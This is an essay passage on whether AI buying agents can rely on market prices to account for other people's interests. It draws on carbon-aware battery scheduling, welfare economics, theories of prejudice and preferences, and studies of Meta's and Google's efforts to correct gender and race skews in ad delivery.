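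Without an adequate carbon price, an agent can still use one in its own decisions. Arciniegas and Hittinger tested this with a simulated 100 MWh storage plant in 22 American regions, using prices from 2014. For each hour, the software chose how much electricity to sell (E, which is negative when it buys) so as to maximize:

Σ (P − V × M) × E

P is the electricity price, M is the marginal emission rate and V is the value the owner puts on avoiding a tonne of CO₂. When V is zero, the software only maximizes profit. As V rises, it first moves charging to cleaner hours that are almost as profitable, and later starts skipping some charge-discharge cycles.

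In many regions, the plant could cut the emissions it caused by 25–50% while losing only 1–5% of its revenue. At $36 a tonne, a 70% cut in California cost $20,000 a year, and a 56% cut in upstate New York cost $30,000. In Texas, a 30% cut cost $85,000, or 11% of revenue. These losses are small for what they achieve, but the researchers doubt that profit-driven owners would accept them voluntarily. An agent that adopted such a schedule without being asked would be giving up its principal's money.

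The agent's carbon value should also fall as the market's carbon price rises. If the damage is $36 a tonne and power stations already pay $12, the agent should add only $24, or it will count some of the damage twice and turn down battery cycles worth running. Under a cap on total emissions, a battery that helps a power station emit less may not reduce the total unless the regulator lowers the cap, because the station can sell its spare permits to another polluter.

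## When is it right to let prices stand in for other people's interests?

An agent that follows prices will often treat other people better than one that ignores them. Battery software can be an exception, because following prices can save its owner money while making the air dirtier, but most purchases don't have this problem.

### The case for following prices

Suppose a tin mine closes. Tin becomes more expensive, so manufacturers around the world use less of it or switch to something else, which leaves more for buyers who can't easily do without it. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, used an example like this to show how little each buyer has to know. A can maker doesn't need to hear about the mine, or about who else wants the tin. If a valuable new use for tin caused the shortage instead, the price would still rise and the can maker would respond in the same way.

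Hayek argued against central planning because he thought no planning board could gather all the scattered facts that buyers and sellers act on, such as which factory has an idle machine. An agent that tried to work out for itself who should have the tin would face the same difficulty. Hayek accepted that the price system works less well when prices are rigid, and rigidity was part of the problem with California's fixed electricity tariffs.

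A price is compact because it leaves out the reasons behind it. A can maker doesn't need to know why tin is scarce. But an agent that sees a low going rate for bookkeepers with foreign accents may be missing the most important fact about that rate, which is that it reflects prejudice against them.

The *first welfare theorem* is a more formal case for markets. It assumes that everybody takes prices as given, there is a market for everything people care about, buyers know what they are buying, and people would always like a little more of something. Under these assumptions, once supply matches demand, no rearrangement could make one person better off without making somebody else worse off. Economists call such an outcome *Pareto efficient*.

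The theorem rules out waste but allows a great deal of unfairness. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because helping the others would leave the owner worse off.

Still, it explains why being outbid is normally nothing to complain about. Suppose one traveller would pay up to £100 for the last room in a hotel and another only £80. If the second traveller got the room for £80, the first could offer her £90 for it and both would be happier.

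To conclude that an agent can safely let prices stand in for other people's interests, we need five premises. Each fails in at least one of the cases described so far:

| Premise | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| Prices include all the costs | Battery owners don't pay for the extra CO₂ |
| Nobody has market power | AI sellers keep prices above the competitive level |
| The distribution of spending power is acceptable | Staples' discounts tended to go to richer areas |
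| The preferences behind the bids deserve to count | Some Airbnb guests appear to avoid Black hosts |
| The principal cares about nothing the market leaves unpriced | A careers website wanted to reach women as well as men |

### Why effects on prices usually cancel out

A buyer who pushes up a price makes other buyers pay more. If that counted as a cost missing from the price, no price would include all the costs. Economists don't normally count it, and the music festival example in the first section shows why.

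Suppose the town has 100 hotel rooms, all full at £60 a night. One festival visitor arrives, and the price has to rise to £61 before an existing guest gives up a room. The other 99 guests lose £1 each, but the hotels gain that £99. The guest who leaves thought the room was worth between £60 and £61, so she loses at most £1.

Now suppose 40 visitors come and one guest leaves for each extra pound on the price:

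| | One visitor | 40 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| New price | £61 | £100 |
| Loss to guests who stay | £99 | £2,400 |
| Loss to guests who leave | About 50p | £800 |
| Gain to hotels | £100 | £4,000 |
| Net gain to guests and hotels | About 50p | £800 |

With 40 visitors, guests and hotels together gain £800 because the rooms have gone from people who valued them at £80 on average to people who paid £100. The visitors may also gain, if they would have paid more than that.

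Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) set out the general argument in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. A small price change moves money between buyers and sellers, and those gains and losses cancel. It also leads some people to change what they buy, but they were nearly indifferent between the options, so they lose almost nothing by switching. If the rest of the market works as the theorem requires, a price-taking agent doesn't need to allow for its own effect on prices.

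This works only if we count everybody. If a foreign company owns the hotels, the town's guests lose money and the gain goes abroad. We also have to treat a pound as worth the same to a guest as to a hotel owner.

### When they don't cancel out

People can't insure themselves against everything. For instance, Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) point out in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* that nobody sells insurance against turning out to have low earning ability. They built a model to show how this affects prices.

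The model has two groups of producers who do well in opposite circumstances. For example, wheat growers might do best in wet years and bean growers in dry ones, with each kind of year equally likely. A grower can raise the bad year's harvest, but each unit gained there takes two units from the good year's harvest.

Without insurance, the growers are cautious, and each produces about 1.12 units in a good year and 0.44 in a bad one. They would all be better off taking more risk and producing about 1.20 units in a good year and 0.40 in a bad one. Wheat would then be cheaper in wet years, when bean growers are short of money, and beans would be cheaper in dry years, when wheat growers are. These price changes would work like insurance. But a single grower can't move the price, so none has a reason to take the extra risk.

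The wheat growers still lose as much money from cheaper wheat as the bean growers gain, but that money matters more to the bean growers in a year when they have less of it.

The improvement in this example is only about 0.1% on the model's measure of wellbeing. In a second example the producers take too much risk. The direction of the error varies, so an agent couldn't turn these results into a general rule such as "be bolder than the market".

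Greenwald and Stiglitz found a similar problem where buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the bookkeepers in a town do work worth £24 an hour and half do work worth £16, but employers can't tell them apart before hiring. If they all applied, employers could pay everyone the average, £20. But if the better bookkeepers can earn £21 working for themselves, they won't apply, and the wage settles at £16. Each of the better bookkeepers then produces £3 an hour less than they would at a firm.

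A subsidy of just over £1 an hour would bring them back. It would cost a little over £100 an hour for all 100 bookkeepers and raise the value of their work by £150. The wage affects who applies, so changing it does more than move money between workers and employers. An agent can't tell from a going rate of £16 that people whose work is worth £24 would work for £21.

Insurance has the same weakness. A careful driver lowers the average cost of accidents, and therefore other people's premiums, but gets almost none of the benefit. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that governments should subsidize things that prevent insured losses, such as fire extinguishers, and tax things that cause them, such as alcohol.

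Greenwald and Stiglitz show that even a single small agent's purchases can matter, because a tiny change in price affects a huge number of people. Suppose an agent buys enough extra gas to generate 1 MWh of electricity. Gas becomes very slightly more expensive, and other companies replace a total of half a MWh of gas power with coal power. At the emission rates used earlier, that adds 225 kg of CO₂, which does about $8 of damage at $36 a tonne. The total is the same whether 100 companies replace 5 kWh each or 10,000 companies replace 0.05 kWh each.

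Real markets always have missing insurance and imperfect information, so Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that some tax or subsidy could almost always make everybody better off. They don't estimate the size of the gains, and they set aside whether a real government would choose the right taxes. They also accept that their simple policy advice no longer applies when a market has several flaws at once. For a single buying agent, price effects are probably worth considering only where they add to a measured harm, such as emissions from coal.

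### Costs that nobody pays

When a price leaves out harm to other people, one remedy is to let those people charge for it. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, suggests that AI agents could do the negotiating. He accepts Greenwald and Stiglitz's view that externalities are everywhere, and argues that governments have relied on blunt rules because it takes too much effort for thousands of people to strike deals with each other. Instead, a household's agent could quote a diesel lorry's agent a fee for using the household's street, and ask for more if a child there has asthma. The lorry's agent would pay the fee or find another route.

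In the haulage example from the first section, the residents' agents would ask for £30, the cost of the damage to their health. The diesel delivery would then cost £130 and the clean one £110, so a buying agent that looked only at the price would choose the clean one. Residents would have a reason to exaggerate the damage, so Krier proposes making people regularly pay a percentage of whatever value they claim.

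If the haulier instead has a right to pollute, the residents would have to pay the buyer at least £10 to switch. The switch would be worth that to them, but households with no money to spare couldn't make the offer. Somebody has to decide who holds the right before the agents start bargaining, and the agents can't work that out from prices.

Advertising auctions leave people out in a less obvious way. A woman who sees a job advert may end up in a better job, but she doesn't bid in the auction. The employer bids what her application is worth to it, and a washing powder brand bids what her purchases are worth to it. The brand can therefore win even if she would benefit far more from the job advert. We can defend the result to the employer by pointing out that the brand valued the space more, but that doesn't justify it to the woman, because neither bid included the benefit to her.

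### Market power and the second best

When sellers collude, their prices overstate the cost of what they sell. Suppose a part costs £5 to make and the sellers charge £8. If the part is worth £7 to an agent's principal, the agent won't buy it, and £2 of value is lost. The agent has still chosen correctly, since paying £8 would leave its principal worse off.

Breaking up a cartel or a monopoly usually helps, but not always. Suppose a monopoly generates electricity for £50 per MWh and does another £20 of damage per MWh to its neighbours. If it charges £70, customers buy only the electricity that is worth its full cost. Competitors then enter the market and the price falls to £50. Customers buy 20 MWh more, which they value at an average of £60 per MWh but which cost £70 per MWh once the damage is included, so society is £200 worse off.

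Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this in a 1956 article. If one of the conditions for the best outcome can't hold, meeting the others may no longer be right. Gradoz (2025) recounts the article's history in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*. An encyclopedia entry, *Theory of Second Best*, finds the idea earlier, in Vilfredo Pareto's work on free trade at the beginning of the twentieth century.

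The theory suggests that fixing an agent one piece at a time may not improve it. In the earlier example, hiding a home's location from a valuation model removed one source of bias but left both houses with inaccurate valuations.

Economists disagree about what to do when nobody knows enough to identify the best correction. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a government should then apply the ordinary rules wherever it can, even if other parts of the economy break them. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of a change depends on its context. The disagreement matters less where somebody can check the result, as the researchers did when they scheduled data centres by marginal emissions and then recalculated how the whole grid would respond.

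The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions whether Lipsey and Lancaster proved that we shouldn't get as close to an ideal as we can. Much depends on what "close" means, because competition in the polluting power market meets one more of the textbook conditions but moves electricity use further from the ideal amount.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from policies to the choice of moral principles. Similarly, a market that satisfies four of the five premises isn't necessarily better than one that satisfies three, so we can't judge an agent's market by counting how many premises it satisfies.

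### Who has the money to bid?

A person's bid depends on how much money they have as well as how much they want something. In the festival town, a woman who has come for a funeral may care far more about getting a room than a well-paid music fan does. If she can spare only £90 and the fan offers £100, the fan gets the room.

The usual answer is the *second welfare theorem*. As Hadfield and Koh summarize it, a market can reach any efficient outcome if society first redistributes what people own. The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first welfare theorem, but it supports the common economic advice to help poorer people with money and leave prices alone. The mourner could then decide whether to spend the money on a hotel or sleep on a cousin's sofa.

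This is a good reason for an agent not to run its own welfare system. If it gave up a room for a stranger to have, it would be spending its principal's money on a guess about the stranger's needs. But the argument depends on somebody doing the redistribution. Greenwald and Stiglitz note that a government may know what kinds of people a price change hurts without knowing who they are. The customers who paid more for a stapler because they lived far from a rival shop were often poorer, and nobody compensated them.

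Krier suggests that agents could bid over commercial matters such as delivery routes, but that matters such as a neighbourhood's character could be decided by an equal vote rather than money. The two kinds of matter are hard to separate. In one of his own examples, a developer wants to put an ugly building on a residential street, which would affect the neighbourhood's character, yet Krier lets the developer go ahead after paying the residents' price.

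### Does competition get rid of prejudice?

We could worry less about prejudice in prices if competition removed it. Becker's argument, which Lambrecht and Tucker also credit to the economist Kenneth Arrow, implies that it does. In the wage example, a bookkeeper with a foreign accent costs £15 an hour, one with a local accent costs £18, and each does £20 worth of work an hour. An unprejudiced firm that hires ten people with foreign accents makes £50 an hour, while a prejudiced firm that hires ten with local accents makes £20. The unprejudiced firm can cut its prices and expand, and other employers who copy it will bid up the £15 wage.

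If Becker is right, enough cost-minimizing agents hiring undervalued workers would close the pay gap. But that may take a long time, and it doesn't help a bookkeeper who accepts £15 today. The gap also can't close this way if something keeps employers from competing for the workers, as state laws did when they barred women from Corning's night shift.

Competition does much less to close pay gaps when the customers are prejudiced. Suppose employers don't mind foreign accents, but clients will pay only £17 an hour for a bookkeeper who has one. A firm makes £2 an hour from each bookkeeper, with or without a foreign accent, so it can't gain by hiring more people who have one. If it paid everybody £18, it would lose £1 an hour on each bookkeeper with a foreign accent. Competition might move these bookkeepers into jobs where clients never hear them, but it wouldn't close the pay gap in jobs where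 clients do.

Housing may be similar. Peter's question about why more people don't buy supposedly underpriced homes is Becker's argument applied to houses. Somebody who buys a $300,000 house for $231,000 gets a cheap place to live, but can't resell it for $300,000 if the next buyers share the prejudice, so investors have less reason to bid up the price.

In advertising auctions, the group that misses out is more expensive to reach, so competition pushes advertisers away from it. In the worked example, an employer with $120 could buy 6,000 views by bidding the same for everybody, but only about 5,660 if it required equal numbers of men and women.

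### Which preferences should count?

If we can't rely on competition to remove prejudice, we need some way of deciding which preferences deserve weight. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed one in The New York Review of Books in 1976. He distinguished *personal preferences*, about what you get yourself, from *external preferences*, about what other people get. Someone who wants a new swimming pool in order to swim has a personal preference, while someone who never swims but wants the pool because they admire athletes has an external one.

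Dworkin thought that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. Suppose a town is choosing between a pool and a theatre, and some people want the pool because they admire swimmers. Each admired swimmer then benefits from an admirer's wish as well as their own, while theatregoers whom nobody admires benefit only from their own. People's chances of getting what they want then depend partly on what others think of them, and Dworkin argued that this denies them the right to be treated as equals.

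Dworkin's main example resembles the problem of a cost-minimizing agent. He imagined an unprejudiced admissions committee at the University of Texas law school in the 1940s. Law firms that hired Black lawyers would have lost the business of big companies, so the committee might have decided that the state's economy needed more white lawyers and had no use for Black ones. Dworkin thought this argument was wrong despite the committee's good intentions, because it depended on other people's contempt. He thought the same would be true if the stated aim were simply to make the community richer.

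He proposed asking whether the same disadvantage would be justified if the prejudice didn't exist. The lower pay for bookkeepers with foreign accents fails this test, since without the prejudice they would earn £18 like everyone else. The washing powder brand does better on it, because it bids more for women since they buy more washing powder, and they could still do so in a town where everybody respected women.

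Dworkin recognized that the two kinds of preference are often hard to separate. Women may do more of the household shopping partly because other people think they should. An Airbnb guest who avoids Black hosts may do so out of contempt, even though choosing where to sleep looks personal.

Dworkin also limited his argument. Suppose a government lets unemployment rise to control inflation, and Black workers lose their jobs first because employers are prejudiced. He thought this might well be unjust, but not for the reason his argument gives, because the prejudice affects who suffers but isn't part of the case for the policy. A company could defend its hiring agent similarly, by arguing that it adopted the agent to save time and that prejudice elsewhere merely affects the results. That may justify having the agent, but it doesn't justify the extra £3 an hour the company makes from each bookkeeper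 with a foreign accent, which comes entirely from the prejudice.

Dworkin's rule arguably excludes too much, because it covers external preferences based on kindness as well as those based on contempt. Someone who pays extra for coffee so that the growers can earn a decent living is acting on an external preference. We could exclude only contempt, but then somebody would have to judge people's motives, which prices don't record. In Dworkin's defence, he was writing about how public institutions justify their policies, not about what shoppers should care about.

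It may also exclude too little. In an essay reprinted in *Rights* (Nino, 1992), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that people's existing preferences are a poor basis for rights, whatever kind they are. A minority's religious freedom shouldn't depend on whether it is lukewarm about religion while the majority is desperate to spread its own practices. Scanlon would weigh benefits and burdens by their importance, using a standard that doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. Sartorius (1981), in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, makes the related argument that Dworkin stays too close to utilitarianism, which judges policies by the total welfare they produce, to take rights seriously enough.

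Scanlon's approach explains the unease about the careers advert better than Dworkin's does. The rival bidders may have respectable motives, but hearing about a career matters more than hearing about washing powder, whatever the two advertisers would pay. Someone has to decide what matters more, however. Legislators can do this for jobs and housing, and voters can remove them if they get it wrong. An agent that made its own ranking would impose it on people who never chose the agent.

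### What the principal wants

The people running the careers website would still have a complaint even if prices included every cost, nobody had market power, money were fairly distributed and there were nothing wrong with the washing powder brand's motives. They wanted to reach women, but that goal was not part of their software's task.

A principal can get exactly what it wants while other people suffer. If a battery's owner doesn't care about the climate, software that saves money but adds CO₂ has served the owner well. The careers website's agent, by contrast, failed the website itself.

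More information about the market wouldn't have helped that agent, just as the school's agent can't learn from fruit prices whether the pupils will eat 500 portions of bananas.

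## What happened when platforms and advertisers tried to correct the skew?

An employer that wants women to see its advert as often as men can give its bidding software a *parity constraint*, a rule that each group must receive a set share of the views. This raises the employer's costs because the software can no longer buy only the cheapest views. The earlier worked example shows by how much.

### Parity in the worked example

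In that example, rivals bid up to 10 cents for each of 10,000 views by men and up to 20 cents for each of 10,000 views by women. The employer bid 4 cents for everybody and got 4,000 views by men and 2,000 by women for $120.

To get 3,000 views from each group, the employer has to win 30% of the auctions in both, which takes a bid of 3 cents for men and 6 cents for women. It pays half its bid on average, so the men's views cost $45 and the women's $90. The 6,000 views cost $135 in total, 12.5% more than with the uniform bid. If the employer can't spend more than $120, it can bid about 2.83 cents for men and 5.66 cents for women and get about 2,830 views from each group. Women then see the advert about 830 more times than with the uniform bid, and men about 1,170 fewer.

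The software bids 6 cents for a view by a woman and 3 cents for a view by a man. It would place the same bids if it valued every view at 4.5 cents, with a 1.5-cent subsidy for each view by a woman and a 1.5-cent charge for each view by a man. The subsidies and charges exist only in the software's calculation, and with 3,000 views of each kind they cancel out, so nobody has to fund them.

The 1.5 cents is the shadow price of the parity constraint. Suppose the employer bought one fewer view by a woman and one more by a man, ending up with 2,999 and 3,001. It would save the 6 cents that the last view by a woman cost and spend 3 cents on the extra view by a man, for a net saving of 3 cents. The gap between the groups would widen by two views, so the employer would save 1.5 cents for each view of difference.

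Partial corrections are much cheaper than full parity:

| Men's share of views | Cost of 6,000 views | What $120 buys |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | $120.00 | 4,000 men, 2,000 women |
| 60% | $122.40 | 3,560 men, 2,380 women |
| 55% | $127.35 | 3,200 men, 2,620 women |
| 50% | $135.00 | 2,830 men, 2,830 women |

At the uniform bid, the last man and the last woman each cost 4 cents, so replacing a man with a woman costs almost nothing. The cost rises to 3 cents per swap by the time the groups are equal. An employer that settled for 55% men would get 70% of the correction for about half the extra cost.

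All of this assumes the employer knows its rivals' bids. A real advertiser would have to find the right bids by trial and error, raising its bid for women whenever too many men were seeing the advert. Meta has built a system that does something similar.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics when they chose who saw housing adverts. The two sides settled within a week. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act then allowed, and agreed to develop the Variance Reduction System.

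The system begins with an advert's *eligible audience*, the people who fit the advertiser's chosen audience and have seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Imana and colleagues set out the two figures that it then compares for each group:

- The *eligible ratio* is the group's share of all the advert views that the eligible audience had in those 30 days, whoever the advertiser was.
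- The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the views of this particular advert.

The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

Variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

In the worked example, men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 67% of the employer's views go to men and 33% to women. Each group's share is about 17 percentage points from its eligible ratio, so the variance is 17%. This is roughly the share of views that would have to move from men to women to remove the skew. The formula halves the sum of the differences because each view that moves changes the figures for two groups. Variance here is different from statistical variance.

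Meta relies on users' stated sex and leaves out people whose sex it doesn't know. It uses surnames and postcodes to estimate whether someone is Black, Hispanic, white or none of these.

The eligible ratio includes views that other advertisers bought. If a washing powder brand outbids the employer for a woman's attention, her view of the washing powder advert still counts towards women's share. The target therefore doesn't fall when women become more expensive to reach. The government's complaint was about Meta's predictions of who would find an advert relevant, but a system that meets this target also has to correct for other advertisers' bids.

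Once an advert is running, the system measures its variance at intervals and adjusts the advertiser's bid with a multiplier in Meta's ranking formula. In the example, multiplying the employer's 4-cent bid by 0.75 for men and by 1.5 for women would produce the 3 and 6 cents that parity requires. Meta's version works less directly, because the software that picks the adjustment doesn't receive the viewer's sex or race. It receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the skew. Meta doesn't disclose these changes or its ordinary bids to advertisers.

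The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes the targets that Meta and the government agreed on in January 2023. By the end of that year, the variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race. For a stricter limit of 5%, the targets were 84.5% for sex and 61% for estimated race.

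The agreement put Meta under court oversight through June 27, 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, so these obligations have probably ended, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. It's unclear whether Meta has kept the system running, though Corpus and Koenecke's June 2026 paper describes it as operating.

### Meeting the target without reaching more people

A platform could hit these targets without giving anybody a better chance of seeing an advert, because the formula counts views rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that the variance would be zero if an advert were shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman.

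A platform can also remove a gap by showing the advert less often to the group that sees it more. In the worked example, it could cut the bid for men from 4 cents to 2 and leave the bid for women unchanged. The employer would get 2,000 views from each group and have $60 left over. The variance would be zero, but no more women would see the advert than before, and men would see it half as often. Researchers call this *levelling down*, and Baumann and colleagues had already found it in simulations of fairness rules for adverts.

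The targets also give every advert above the minimum size the same weight. To see how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues analysed about 33,000 American political adverts from 2024, because Meta publishes figures on their spending and views. A small number of large campaigns received most of the adverts' 1.3 billion views. Under the target for race, Meta could miss the 10% limit on 19% of adverts. A platform that picked those adverts at random would exempt about 19% of views from the limit, while one that picked the largest would exempt 79%. The researchers don't show that Meta picked the largest adverts, and housing adverts may vary less in size than political ones.

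The settlement provided for an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid with the government's consent. Guidehouse assessed how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race, added up views and calculated the variance. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied and ran no adverts of its own. It also received no information about costs, so it had no way to tell whether the system was making housing adverts more expensive.

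### What the system did to real adverts

Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by running the same adverts with and without it. Meta turns the system on when an advertiser declares that an advert is for housing, and can reject housing adverts that aren't declared. So the researchers took adverts for other things and declared one copy of each as housing.

The researchers used six adverts. They expected Facebook to show one, for a hair product, mostly to Black women and another, for golf, mostly to white men. Of the other four, two were for universities, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product. Each copy ran for a day with a budget of $20 and got about 1,500 views. The researchers measured race and sex in separate tests and repeated each test on three audiences of North Carolina voters, which made 36 pairs.

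Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests that measured it. With the system on, it was below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15 of them. The audience for the hair product advert went from 60–65% Black to 43–44% Black. The tests by sex are less informative, because in 15 of the 18 the variance was under 5% even without the system.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of their own adverts with the system on. This makes a small variance more likely, since those adverts will tend to be close to their own average. The tests show that the system gave very different adverts similar audiences, but not that the shared mix was the right one. If high prices had kept one group away from all six adverts, the estimated target for that group would have fallen too, and the variance would still have looked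 small.

The evidence on cost doesn't depend on that estimate. With the system on, the adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. The two figures measure nearly the same thing, because the budget was always $20. The 12% is close to the 12.5% in the worked example only by coincidence, since the example uses invented rival bids and counts views instead of people.

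In the example, parity with a fixed budget at least brings in more women, but on Facebook the group that was missing out didn't always gain. For the six pairs involving the hair product, the researchers expected the system to reduce the number of Black people and women who saw the advert and increase the number of white people and men. In four of the six, both groups in the comparison lost. In a fifth, one group lost heavily and the other gained far less. These are small tests of a single advert, but they show that levelling down can happen in practice.

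Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the system not reduce an advert's total views, or having Meta bear some of the cost. In the worked example, Meta could rank the advert as if the employer had bid 6 cents for each woman, but never charge the employer more than the 4 cents it offered. The employer would still get 3,000 views from each group but would pay $125 instead of $135, and Meta would give up the $10 difference.

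### Splitting the budget

*Budget splitting* replaces one campaign with several, each with its own budget and aimed at one group. Using the same six adverts, the researchers divided $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. In the large majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

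The worked example suggests a reason. The cheapest way to reach equal numbers is to make one bid for all the men and a higher one for all the women, which two separate campaigns with the right budgets do. Software that has to guess from other information whether to raise or lower a bid will sometimes raise it for the wrong person, which wastes money. Meta's system may also have been at a disadvantage because it took a few hours to start working and the campaigns lasted only a day.

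Spending the same amount on two groups can still produce an unequal audience. In the earlier example, where men were online in the morning and women in the evening, the employer in effect spent $60 on each group, and the audience was still 59% male. To reach equal numbers of men and women, the employer would have to spend $40 on men and $80 on women.

Corpus and Koenecke ran into this problem with the state agency that advertised help for people starting businesses. The agency wanted an audience that was half men and half women, like the state's population. Its original campaigns ran from April to November 2024. The split versions ran for six weeks in January and February 2025, with half the money for each sex.

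Google classifies users as male, female or unknown. The agency didn't want to leave out the unknown group, whose members are more likely to have a non-binary gender identity or to be poor, since poor people tend to leave fewer traces online. Google doesn't let advertisers target unknown users alone, but an advertiser that excludes men reaches both women and unknown users. To keep the agency from bidding against itself, the researchers alternated between two pairs of campaigns. One pair had a campaign for women and another for men and unknown users, and the other pair had a campaign for men and another for women and unknown users.

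The table shows men's share among the people whose sex Google had inferred:

| | Original campaign | Split, one sex only | Split, one sex plus unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing clicks: spending | 56.3% | 49.9% | 53.2% |
| Maximizing clicks: views | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Maximizing conversions: views | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

In the one-sex campaigns that maximized clicks, the agency spent equal amounts on men and women, but men still got 52.2% of the views. These figures imply that a view by a woman cost about 10% more than a view by a man. At those prices, the agency would have needed to spend a little over 52% of the money on women to get equal views.

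Giving equal budgets to separate campaigns for men and women increased the skew when the campaigns maximized conversions. The original campaign's audience had slightly more women than men, but with equal budgets men outnumbered women by a wider margin. Corpus and Koenecke recommend adjusting the budgets as a campaign runs.

The evidence that the version with unknown users reduced the skew is weak, although the researchers present it as a useful middle ground. In the campaigns that maximized clicks, men's share of views fell by only 0.3 percentage points, and the margin of error, 53.3% to 56.1%, includes the original 55%. The researchers also count a result as equal if its margin of error includes 50%, which makes the test easier for a short campaign to pass because less data means a wider margin. The 53.2% share of spending passes because its range is 49.5% to 56.8%, but that range also includes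 the original 56.3%.

Narrower targeting also raised the cost of a view. Campaigns aimed at one sex cost the most, and including users of unknown sex reduced both the cost and the price gap between men and women. Some of the increase may have come from running the two sets of campaigns at different times of year, or from new campaigns often doing poorly while the platform is still learning. Still, the worked example predicts a higher cost. The higher cost doesn't contradict the Facebook result, because Imana and colleagues compared splitting against Meta's system, not against an ordinary campaign.

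Advertisers can also create a skew through settings that don't mention any group. Google gives non-profit organisations free advertising but limits their bids to $2 per click. Corpus and Koenecke want Google to remove this limit because it can shut out people who cost more to reach, who in their study were women.

### Job adverts and the people allowed to correct them

The agency could split its campaign by sex because it was advertising advice and grants. American advertisers can't split campaigns for jobs, housing or credit this way, because the platforms don't let them choose audiences for those ads by demographic group. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025) that Meta has similar restrictions in Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories.

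The ban makes sense because an employer that can run a separate campaign for women can also choose not to run one. But it also stops an employer from paying more to reach women. In the worked example, separate bids would give the employer equal numbers of men and women for $135. With a single bid for everybody, it can get equal numbers only by bidding 20 cents and buying every impression, which costs $1,500. Its other option is to change the campaign's goal and hope that women's behaviour makes up for the higher price of reaching them, as it seems to have done when the state agency asked for conversions.

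The remaining option is for the platform to adjust bids by group, which doesn't give advertisers the power to exclude anyone. Meta chose to extend its system to job and credit adverts, although the settlement's targets applied only to housing. Imana and colleagues tested the extension by declaring the hair product advert as a job or credit advert. Its audience was 55–60% Black, which was much closer to the result without the system than to the 43–44% it got as a housing advert. The variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one advert and measured only race, so we don't know how well the system corrects a skew by sex in real job adverts.

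European equality bodies have also held the platform responsible. The Dutch and French cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid Facebook to show real job adverts in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* (2025), the audience was 90.9% male for jobs such as mechanic and 78.6% female for jobs such as preschool teacher.

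The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Dutch equal treatment law applied because showing people job adverts is a service that Meta's Irish company provides. The complainants' lawyers explain the reasoning in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* (2025). The institute found that the tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also said Meta had a duty to investigate how much its algorithm stereotyped people and to counteract this.

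The complainants therefore didn't have to show how the algorithm worked, which outsiders can rarely do. Meta accepted that data on users' gender can be part of the algorithm. It also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but the institute didn't find any.

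It's less clear what the Dutch duty requires when the skew comes from prices. A platform could stop its predictions from stereotyping women and still show them fewer job adverts because other advertisers outbid the employers. The American targets would have covered this, since they applied to the makeup of the audience, whatever the cause. The Dutch duty is about stereotyping, and a washing powder brand's bid needn't involve any. But indirect discrimination covers neutral practices that put one sex at a disadvantage, and selling views to the highest bidder could be one.

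France's Defender of Rights found that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* (2025). It recommended that Meta's Irish company and Facebook France ensure job adverts are shown without discrimination, and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta said it disagreed and was assessing its options, according to Reuters.

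Meta declined to comment to CNN on the Dutch decision. When CNN reported on the tests in 2023, a spokesperson said that Meta doesn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. That doesn't answer the complaint, because Global Witness was testing how Facebook's own algorithm delivered the adverts. The policy also means that an employer who noticed the skew couldn't have fixed it with a separate campaign for women.

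The Dutch decision isn't legally binding, though Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. The French deadline passed in January 2026. Meta doesn't appear to have announced any change to the algorithm in response to either ruling.

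## What should an autonomous buyer be told besides the price?

Suppose an office manager tells an AI agent to buy printer toner as cheaply as possible. The manager also wants cartridges that don't leak, and would rather not buy from a factory that locks its fire exits, but the instruction mentions neither.

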